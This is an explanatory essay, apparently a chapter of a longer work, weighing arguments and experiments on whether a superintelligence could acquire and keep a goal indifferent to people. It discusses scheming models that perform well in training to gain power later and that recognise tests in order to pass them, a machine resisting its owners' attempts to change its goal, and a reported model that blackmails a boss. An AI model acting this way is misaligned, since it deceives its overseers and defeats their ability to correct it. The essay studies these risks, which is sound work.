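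A goal that arose in training might be harder to describe than maximising paperclips. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopaedia entry on the thought experiment, gives the machine an exact score, the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts. According to a note below the entry, researchers who warn of a paperclip maximiser don't necessarily expect a goal that anyone could recognise or state so simply. The goal only has to differ from what people want by enough that a machine pursuing it to the limit would leave a world as worthless as one full of paperclips. Such a goal might be partly about people but based on a wrong idea of them, in which case it would not strictly be indifferent.

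Yudkowsky and Soares support the idea with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and then invented sweeteners and contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their book on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that their argument isn't based on evidence and that they offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy does show that a selection process can produce minds that want something other than what it selected for, but not how often this happens. Unlike natural selection, developers can also inspect the results and change the training to correct them.

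### Parcels and doorbells

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by giving it one point for each parcel it delivers. In training, every successful delivery ends with the robot ringing the doorbell. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels and a robot whose goal is to ring doorbells will then act the same way and get the same score, so the scores don't favour the first goal over the second.

The company releases the robot, and for years it delivers parcels perfectly because that is still the easiest way to make doorbells ring. Once it becomes able to manufacture doorbells, it can make more of them ring by building its own. A superintelligence with this goal would have as much use for the Earth's metal as a paperclip maximiser, even though the company only ever rewarded it for deliveries.

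Lauro Langosco and colleagues observed a harmless case in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning". They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

This result is encouraging because the agent could instead have learned some bizarre rule that also fit the extra levels. But the researchers knew which two things to separate in those levels. The company could likewise train its robot on a few streets without doorbells, but only if somebody realised that doorbells might matter.

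*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes precise how closely two goals have to agree. Let *G*<sub>H</sub>(*π*) be the value of a plan *π* to people, and *G*<sub>S</sub>(*π*) the machine's score for it on the same scale. Suppose that

|*G*<sub>S</sub>(*π*) − *G*<sub>H</sub>(*π*)| ≤ *ε* for every plan *π* the machine could choose.

Then the plan with the highest score is worth at most 2*ε* less to people than the best plan available, because the score can overstate the first plan's value by at most *ε* and understate the second's by at most *ε*. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and *ε* is 2, people lose at most 4 points.

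The guarantee holds only if the two goals differ by at most *ε* on every possible plan. On the training streets, the bell goal and the parcel goal agree perfectly, so *ε* appears to be zero. But a superintelligence could also cover the planet with ringing doorbells, which would get the maximum score under the bell goal and be worth nothing to anybody. A small error on the examples that engineers have tested therefore doesn't rule out an enormous error on a plan that only a more capable machine would find.

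The paper also cautions that a faulty goal isn't enough to establish an existential outcome. The system would need the ability to cause one.

### Behaving well for the wrong reason

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in their 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization". They considered a trained network that itself searches through options for the one that scores highest on an objective represented within the network. Such a network could find new ways to satisfy that objective when circumstances changed, as the robot did when it learned to make bells.

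A sufficiently knowledgeable network might also work out that it is in training. If its goal is to maximise entropy and it says so, or starts wasting electricity, SGD will adjust its weights until it stops. It might therefore answer every question helpfully and wait until nobody can change it before pursuing its goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later.

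Scheming would make good test results less reassuring. The bell-loving robot behaves well in tests because they happen not to separate bells from parcels, so a better test would catch it. A schemer would try to recognise the better test and pass that too.

Carlsmith argues that if behaving well in training is an effective way to gain power, a very wide variety of long-term goals would lead a machine to do so. He puts the chance of this kind of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is coherently goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware that it is in training, and trained with ordinary present methods on long, realistic tasks. That estimate covers scheming for any goal, not just an indifferent one, and it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. A schemer might care about its own survival, AI systems in general, or, in part, people.

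He also gives several reasons why scheming might not happen. SGD keeps adjusting a model's weights even while the model performs well, so a schemer might fail to protect its goal. It might judge its chance of getting power too small to justify the effort. Plotting takes extra reasoning, so a schemer may score lower than a model that simply does the task. Until a model understands that it is in training, SGD will penalise such a goal whenever it leads to worse results.

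Developers could strengthen some of these pressures. Carlsmith suggests training models on shorter tasks, and training them more intensively on deliberately difficult cases before they understand their situation.

### Most possible goals

One reason to expect an indifferent goal is that there are so many of them. A machine could maximise paperclips, squiggles, bells or the number of primes it has written down, and only a small fraction of possible goals would make it look after people. If training could produce any of the goals that lead to good behaviour, it seems likely to produce one that is indifferent to us.

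In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They use an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, showing it only 992 worked examples out of 100 million possible pairs. With 19,999 possible sums for each pair, there are about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> ways to fill in the remaining answers, and nearly all of them are wrong for almost every pair. The network still learned to add, which it would have had no realistic chance of doing if training picked at random from the rules that fit the examples.

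Networks can learn bad rules, so inability does not explain this either. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a network for doing badly on fresh examples. It still got nearly everything right on its training data, but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent. The bad networks had weights quite close to those of the good ones, yet ordinary training with SGD did not lead to them.

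This is a strong objection to treating every goal as equally likely, and Thorstad made a related complaint about shuffled values. Counting possible goals doesn't let us predict which one training will produce unless we also know how training selects among them.

Defenders of the argument, including Hubinger in the comments below the essay, answer that simpler goals should get more weight because more settings of the model's parameters produce them. A standard way to do this halves a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the intended goal has a thousand rivals and each takes ten more bits to describe, their combined weight is 1,000/1,024 of the intended goal's, or about equal. If each takes ten fewer bits, the rivals outweigh the intended goal by about a million to one.

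Much therefore depends on whether entropy, or squiggles, would be a simpler goal for a network to learn than human welfare. A superintelligence would need detailed concepts of people, honesty and well-being to understand the world, whatever its goal. Carlsmith argues that its goal then only has to point to one of its concepts. If it has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits, whether that concept is "entropy", which has a short formula, or "human welfare", which nobody has managed to define at any length. He gives the simplicity argument little weight on its own, and thinks the disadvantages of plotting probably outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal.

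The calculation is somewhat too favourable to the good goal. "Entropy" might be a single concept, whereas what the designers want might combine many concepts in the right proportions, and each would lengthen the description. A similar concept, such as "what people approve of when asked", might also be as easy to specify as the intended goal and earn a higher score.

In another reply below Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter argues that the comparison with addition is incomplete. Developers notice when a network has only memorised its examples because it fails on new problems, but a schemer answers new problems well to avoid detection. The success of neural networks at addition is therefore good evidence against crude misgeneralisation but much weaker evidence against scheming. The commenter accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for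 other reasons.

### The trouble with choosing at random

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, traces the difficulty to Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The puzzle is to find the chance that a straight line drawn across the circle at random is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you join two random points on the edge, it is 1/3.
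- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the line, it is 1/4.

All three methods choose "at random". The question has no answer until somebody says how the line is to be chosen.

The probability that a "random" goal is safe depends on how we group the possible goals. If we divide them into goals that protect people and goals that don't, and treat the two groups as equally likely, the probability is one half. If we instead list a million things a machine might maximise, one of which is human welfare, and treat each as equally likely, the probability is one in a million. Neither figure is based on how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a machine.

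A commenter on the post objects that, on almost any reasonable description, goals friendly to humans are a tiny fraction of possible goals. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replies that perhaps only a vanishing fraction of the possible DNA for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse would give them legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. We don't yet know whether training produces "don't kill us" as readily, or how hard it would be to make training do so.

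The two are closer than they sound. The commenter guesses that a random network would have practically no chance of being friendly, that learning from human text might raise the chance to about 20 per cent, and that further training might raise it to about half. Although he says these were the first numbers that came into his head, nearly all of the final figure comes from training rather than from the count, so the useful evidence has to come from studying trained systems.

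### Is there a goal in there at all?

Belrose and Pope's second objection is that a network may contain no goal for SGD to get wrong. On their view, a network learns many habits that suit particular situations, and its "goal" is a convenient summary of its behaviour. They think SGD would be unlikely to build a separate "goal slot", which training could fill with either welfare or squiggles, because that design would be inefficient. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

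Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considered vastly more plans, they expect it would find ones that exploit quirks of the second program, such as having the staff clean the room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers, even though its inner goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits.

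This shows that a system can search harder for a high inner score without becoming a schemer. It is less reassuring about indifference, because the patient doesn't get the operation. The system ends up pursuing a pattern that used to accompany good medicine but no longer does, which is the same problem as in the doorbell example.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor similarly asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at a fly or at a small black dot. In a pond where most black dots are flies, natural selection doesn't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about which one the frog is aiming at, and that it's enough for a system to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. That seems right for the frog in its pond. But a superintelligence could create situations nobody had met before, so how it behaves in unfamiliar situations matters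 most.

### Runaway numbers

Experiments on language models can show whether trained systems drift towards single-minded maximising, at least in simple settings. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks. Each model played each task ten times, for 100 turns each time, and saw its full history and its separate scores after every turn.

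One task was to keep two quantities near a target of 100. Both drifted at random, and the model could add to either but never subtract, so it sometimes had to wait. It gained a point for each unit it added. If a quantity was more than ten units from its target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the gap.

In one run, GPT-4o mini managed the first quantity well throughout but lost control of the second. From turn 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, with occasional pauses, until it added 325 on turn 99. By then the second quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target. On that turn the model gained 325 points for adding units and lost about 110,000.

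In another task, the model divided up to ten units a turn between two stocks. Rewards shrank as each stock grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units at first, but by turn 11 it was putting all ten into the first stock, and it kept doing so until the end. The stocks finished at 1,076 and 154. Under the scoring formula, the model earned about 254 points from harvesting, while an even split would have earned about 337, and it lost 460 points to the imbalance penalty on the last turn alone. Telling the models to keep a balance helped but didn't prevent such failures.

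Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near a target. In the other tasks, some runs went well throughout, and many went well for tens of turns before failing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser, and that the models were not merely confused.

The behaviour resembles a maximiser's, but a true maximiser would have acted differently. If its goal were to raise its total score, it would have stopped adding. If its goal were only to add as much as possible, it would have typed an enormous number on the first turn, since the task set no upper limit. Going up by five each time looks much more like a language model continuing a sequence, and "self-imitation" is the first explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose list. They also consider a learned habit of maximising when uncertain, and training that adds several rewards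 together so that a high score on one can make up for neglect of another. They claim to have described the behaviour, not its cause.

The published results are selected runs, not the overall rate of each failure, and both models date from 2024. The experiment shows that a system can produce more and more of something even if it has no goal of increasing anything. That would be dangerous in a machine running a chemical plant, but it isn't evidence that such a machine would resist people who tried to stop it.

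### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A machine that wanted squiggles would go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the mistakes of present models have this character. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose three faulty thermostats are each meant to hold a room at 20 °C.

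| Temperature on repeated attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 °C | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 °C half the time, 23 °C the other half | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 °C half the time, 24 °C the other half | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

A thermostat that secretly wanted 23 °C would be in the first row.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 attempts at each question or task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked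 about being disconnected.

Larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as inconsistent as smaller versions or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

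The paper concludes that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is the best evidence here against the squiggle story as a description of present models, but it doesn't readily apply to a superintelligence.

Part of the reason is that variance is easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If the third thermostat averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, and bias would make up four fifths of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo. But a superintelligence that could plan for centuries would need some way of correcting its random mistakes, and that would leave any consistent error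 in place.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe training rewarded roughly the right thing on those tasks. They worry that if designers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. A scheming model would answer the test questions correctly, so measuring errors would reveal little of its scheming.

Their theoretical case for expecting incoherence is another counting argument, and it has a familiar weakness. They argue that systems that steadily optimise one fixed quantity are a tiny share of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect AI systems to become optimisers without considerable effort. But developers are making that effort, because a machine that keeps to its task for weeks is worth more than one that drifts off task.

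The two experiments' findings are compatible, although one group stresses runaway patterns and the other stresses inconsistency. A model that keeps increasing one quantity without limit in half its runs and does well in the rest would look single-minded in a bad run, even though its behaviour is inconsistent overall. A squiggle maximiser would have to keep the same goal from one run to the next.

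### Motives learned from people

Even if training produces lasting goals, they may not be strange ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn by predicting billions of texts that people wrote. Developers then reward the answers that people prefer. The resulting system takes its goals from its users and has no drive of its own.

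The paper argues that living things want to survive because natural selection removed those that didn't, whereas AI systems have been selected for usefulness. If its data centre lost power, a language model would stop without trying to restore it. The paper therefore predicts that AI will be too submissive, and identifies chatbots that agree with deluded or suicidal users as a greater concern than chatbots that want to conquer them.

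This gives a good reason to doubt that a language model would come to want squiggles. People write about wanting money, friendship, revenge or a quiet life, not squiggles. A system that learned its motives from human text would probably end up with a mixture of them rather than a single goal to maximise. It might be unpleasant in ways we know from history, or it might have the small and possibly misdirected concern for people that Christiano and Soares argue about.

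The argument that AI can't want to survive is weaker. Even without an evolved survival instinct, a machine could act to stay switched on if that helped it achieve another goal, which is the point of instrumental convergence. The paper describes a model that tries to save a user's job by digging up material to blackmail the user's boss. According to the paper, guardrails should prevent obvious cases like this one. But the example shows how a system with no ambitions of its own could still take harmful steps toward a goal someone else gave it.

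Selection for usefulness also leaves open what the useful system wants. The robot that loved doorbells was extremely useful.

Later training can change the attitudes a model has absorbed from text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of a model whose further training data was 0, 75 or 100 per cent harmful. At 75 per cent, the model's measured self-interest shifted by 21 percentage points when it answered without reasoning first. At 100 per cent, it shifted by 40 points, and the model's attitude to human oversight shifted by 23.

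After 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), the 21-point shift shrank to 5 points and the 40-point shift to 20. A developer who tested only the answers given after reasoning might conclude that the 75 per cent version had hardly changed. The shifts involve self-interest and obedience, which are recognisably human concerns, and nothing in the results suggests a goal as alien as maximising entropy.

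Much depends on how developers would train a superintelligence. If it learned mostly from human writing and human judgements, its motives might stay mixed and fairly familiar. But reasoning models already get more of their training from reinforcement learning, in which a score may depend only on whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Such scores don't reward kindness, boredom or a sense of when to stop, and years of this training might weaken these traits or leave them unchanged. We can't tell which from the experiments on present models, because they are too short and too simple.

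## Would a superintelligence see the goal as pointless and drop it?

Suppose that training or carelessness did produce a machine whose only goal was to maximise entropy. Many people think it would drop the goal, because a machine intelligent enough to enclose the Sun would also see that entropy is not worth pursuing. Some of them mean that the machine would realise its makers never wanted this, and others mean that it would discover what is right and act on it. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a more technical objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses.

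### The orthogonality thesis

All three complaints concern the orthogonality thesis, though Müller and Cannon accept it for one kind of intelligence and object only to its use in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would be a possible mind. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a machine that wanted to be as stupid as possible, which would not stay superintelligent for long.

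The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the slide from claiming that a hostile mind could exist to claiming that one is likely. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Neither wanted anything as strange as maximising entropy, so human examples support only a modest version of the thesis.

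*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the thesis with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Reason can tell you how to get what you want, but it cannot create a want by itself. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (Hume Texts Online), Hume says a desire can be unreasonable only if it depends on something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve it. As an example of the first, someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious stops longing for it on learning that it tastes of nothing.

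An entropy maximiser would pass both of Hume's tests, because entropy exists (leaving aside the problem of how to group microscopic states) and making black holes is a very effective way to increase it. Readers who find this absurd probably think that Hume left something out, and many philosophers agree with them.

Bostrom does not rely on Hume being right. Müller and Cannon quote a footnote in which he says his thesis is compatible with beliefs sometimes motivating action by themselves. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), he answers critics by supposing that a machine could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing else would divert it from them.

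### Knowing what someone meant

In a common example, programmers ask a machine to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this is incoherent, because the machine can overpower humanity yet believes that benevolence might require doing something violent to people against their will.

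A superintelligence would also know that its reasoning could go wrong. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short. When its programmers explain that the drip results from a design error, the story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that a real machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe, though in a forum version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only "(probably) safer".

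The usual reply is that a superintelligence could know what somebody wanted without wanting it too, just as a con man may understand his victim's wishes perfectly without sharing them. This also applies to Pinker's point about misunderstood instructions. An entropy maximiser might well doubt its reasoning, but its doubts would be about how to achieve its goal, such as whether it had calculated a black hole's mass correctly.

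Loosemore is still right that a machine told to do what its designers meant would become safer as it understood them better. He is also right that a machine with a firm rule to ask its programmers before acting would be behaving oddly if it rewired their brains before asking.

He also doubts that a superintelligence would keep its goal separate from what it knows. In the design he favours, many weak constraints combine to produce a decision, and the system's values depend on much of its knowledge. He points out that people, about seven billion of them, are already general intelligences of this kind, while nobody has built one of the rigid, logical kind.

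But these are reasons to expect a machine with a different goal. If somebody did build an entropy maximiser, it could accept that its reasoning was fallible without concluding that entropy was the wrong thing to pursue.

### Why a maximiser would keep its goal

A machine that can rewrite its own program could presumably change its final goal. To decide whether to do so, it would need to compare the old goal with the new one, and its only standard for comparing them is the old goal.

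In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems. It decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips. That is nearly always its current goal, so it keeps it. For the same reason, it resists its owners' attempts to change its goal. Tegmark gives a human parallel, asking whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill the people you love.

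A superintelligence could still have reason to change its goal if other agents reward or punish it for having that goal. In Häggström's example, a paperclip maximiser faces a stronger machine that can read its code. The stronger machine threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because doing so will now produce the most paperclips. An entropy maximiser might similarly give up its goal if a rival credibly promised to drop enough stars into black holes.

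Everitt and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because this makes others more willing to deal with it. People could exploit such exceptions only if they could make the machine an offer or threat large enough to matter to it.

The argument also applies only to changes that the machine chooses. Its goal might shift by accident while it was redesigning itself. If each of a hundred redesigns had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that it survived them all would be only 37 per cent, so a careful maximiser would put a lot of effort into checking each redesign. If the goal changed anyway, the accident would not make the new goal more likely to favour humans.

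### Soldiers and generals

Müller and Cannon think that both main premises of the usual argument for existential risk are true if read charitably. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They take "intelligence" here to mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is the orthogonality thesis, where they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

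They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is as the battle changes and may give up one battle to win the war.

If the machine is like the general, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also reconsider its final goal. People do this and sometimes change their goals. If it is like the foot soldier, it is unclear how it would become dangerous. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess and Go better than any human but knows nothing about the world outside the board. People who worry about AI imagine an improved Go program that thinks "I cannot win if I am turned off" but never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first thought but not the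 second.

Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider both thoughts without accepting them. It could also consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and would conclude that it isn't. Keeping a promise that has no effect on the number of wins is not better than breaking it if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that some actions are better than others and ignore this, since it cares only about Go. Häggström considers all the reasoning in these examples instrumental. The same could be said of the general's reasoning, since she reconsiders each battle because she wants to win the war.

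The comparison with AlphaZero also has a simpler answer, which is that AlphaZero's goal concerns positions on a board, so it can pursue that goal without knowing about power stations. Total entropy depends on the whole universe, so a machine trying to maximise it would have to think about the Sun, people and itself just to compare its plans. It would need to think that broadly, but it could do so without being able to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

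Häggström's reply has a weakness, which came up when the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. This makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser never changes its goal in this way. It leaves open whether a superintelligence can have a goal that fixed, and Häggström admits that assuming it can is a little circular.

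Müller and Cannon accept that their conclusion could be wrong, and that purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Would moral truths change its mind?

The circularity matters most if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. Häggström calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three things:

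- some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks (moral realism);
- a sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones;
- knowing them compels it to act on them.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum essay, argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. A superintelligent entropy maximiser would then probably be impossible, however carefully someone tried to build it.

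In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. About 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must have some motive or reason to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle the question, but this one suggests that most of these specialists don't hold both views.

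Dung also argues that internalism would not protect us even if it were true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and would say the same of a machine that announced "killing is wrong" and then killed everybody to make paperclips. Internalism would affect how we should describe the machine's statement, but it wouldn't stop the machine from killing us.

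This is a good reply to the claim that internalism makes a superintelligence safe by definition. It is less effective against the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that intelligence and ethical sensitivity might develop together. Dung reports that Railton cites evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If each ability depends on the other, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

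Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from being motivated by it, and that engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing as their designers intended. But a video game requires much narrower abilities than taking over a planet, and Dung leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could produce a system with the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. Railton's evidence about psychopaths is also limited because it comes from humans, and a machine might learn about the world very differently from a child. Railton's suggestion gives some reason to expect that an amoral superintelligence would be harder to build, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

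Even a machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. If this is the true morality, the machine would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would kill us all. Bostrom suggests that if we could choose the machine's values, we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let it convert the other hundred billion galaxies. But a machine compelled by moral truth to maximise pleasure would have no reason to leave us a galaxy.

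### People change their minds

Tegmark doubts that intelligent agents keep their goals, because people often don't. Children become far more intelligent as they grow up, and many give up their childhood ambitions. He knows of no evidence that goals stop changing above some level of intelligence, and sees hints that more intelligent people may be more willing to change theirs.

He also suggests that a machine might come to understand its own design and find the goal its programmers gave it banal, much as people who understand evolution still use contraceptives.

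People's use of contraceptives doesn't support the hope that a machine would drop its goal, because most people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They wanted things like sex, love and perhaps a few children, and they went on wanting them after Darwin explained where such desires came from. A machine that behaved the same way would ignore what its programmers had intended and keep pursuing whatever it had come to want, which might be maximum entropy.

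Changes of ambition are better evidence for Tegmark's view. Dung suggests that our truly final goals might be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which people do not revise. This is not entirely convincing, because hunger strikers refuse food for something they care about more. Häggström thinks that people may change their goals because they are confused about what they want, and that a machine with one clear goal would not share this confusion.

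Müller and Cannon note that people often reconsider a goal when it conflicts with another. A lawyer, for example, may reconsider her ambition when she sees that it is destroying her friendships. An entropy maximiser has no second goal that could lead it to reconsider the first. Tegmark's evidence therefore applies best to machines with several motives, as a system trained on human writing might have. It gives little reason to think that a pure maximiser would give up its goal.

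### Goals that turn out to be empty

A machine with only one goal could still lose it by discovering that the goal made no sense, as Tegmark's machine did when it learned that there were no souls to send to heaven. Such a goal is the first kind of unreasonable desire that Hume described.

But a strict maximiser might keep pursuing its goal. Suppose its goal is to send as many souls to heaven as possible, and it becomes 99.9999 per cent sure that souls do not exist. If they don't, every plan sends zero souls to heaven, so all plans score the same. Its choice therefore depends only on the one-in-a-million chance that souls do exist, and it goes on encouraging people to attend church. It would stop only if it became completely certain that souls do not exist, or if it was designed to look for a new goal when the old one seemed empty.

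When this kind of failure does happen, it is more likely to affect a humane goal than a physical one. A machine whose goal was to keep people alive would need to know what counts as a person. That is easy while every human body has one mind. If the machine could copy a brain, merge two brains or pause one for a thousand years, it would have to decide how many people there were and whether anybody had died. Deciding whether they were flourishing would be harder still. Physical quantities such as temperature, energy and entropy raise fewer questions of this kind, although defining entropy has difficulties of its own.

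If reflection eliminates goals that depend on confused concepts, a superintelligence may drop "help people flourish" sooner than "maximise entropy". This weakens the hope that it would outgrow a foolish goal.

The difference may be small, because a vague concept can still refer to something real. A mountain exists even though a geographer can't say exactly where it ends. People exist too, unlike souls on Tegmark's account. A machine that cared about people could find a reasonable way to treat copied brains, or ask people what they thought.

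### Where reflection would have to lead

Even if a superintelligence concluded that maximising entropy was pointless, it might still not value people. It might decide that nothing was worth doing and switch itself off, which would be fine for us. But it might instead decide to prove theorems or arrange galaxies in beautiful patterns, and then it would still want our matter and energy.

Häggström, developing an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends up at the true morality. There might also be a limited number of end points, in which case the result would depend on the machine's starting goal. Anyone who relies on reflection for safety needs a reason to think that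 a machine that starts with the goal of maximising entropy would end up with one that requires living people.

A superintelligence would also have to come to value people soon enough to spare them. If that took a thousand years of thought, the machine might already have taken the Earth apart.

Reflection could also lead a machine away from a good goal. Tegmark raised his doubts about goal retention as a problem for people trying to build a friendly superintelligence, which might also come to regard its goal as banal. If greater intelligence tends to make machines abandon their original goals, a machine built to protect us would be just as likely to abandon its goal as an indifferent one.

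Moral realists can answer that both machines would be drawn to the same true morality, but they would need to show that this morality favours human survival. Someone who doubts moral realism could argue that a machine trained on human writing would start with some concern for people and use it to judge its other aims. This is plausible for a machine with a mixture of human motives, but an entropy maximiser would have no such concern.
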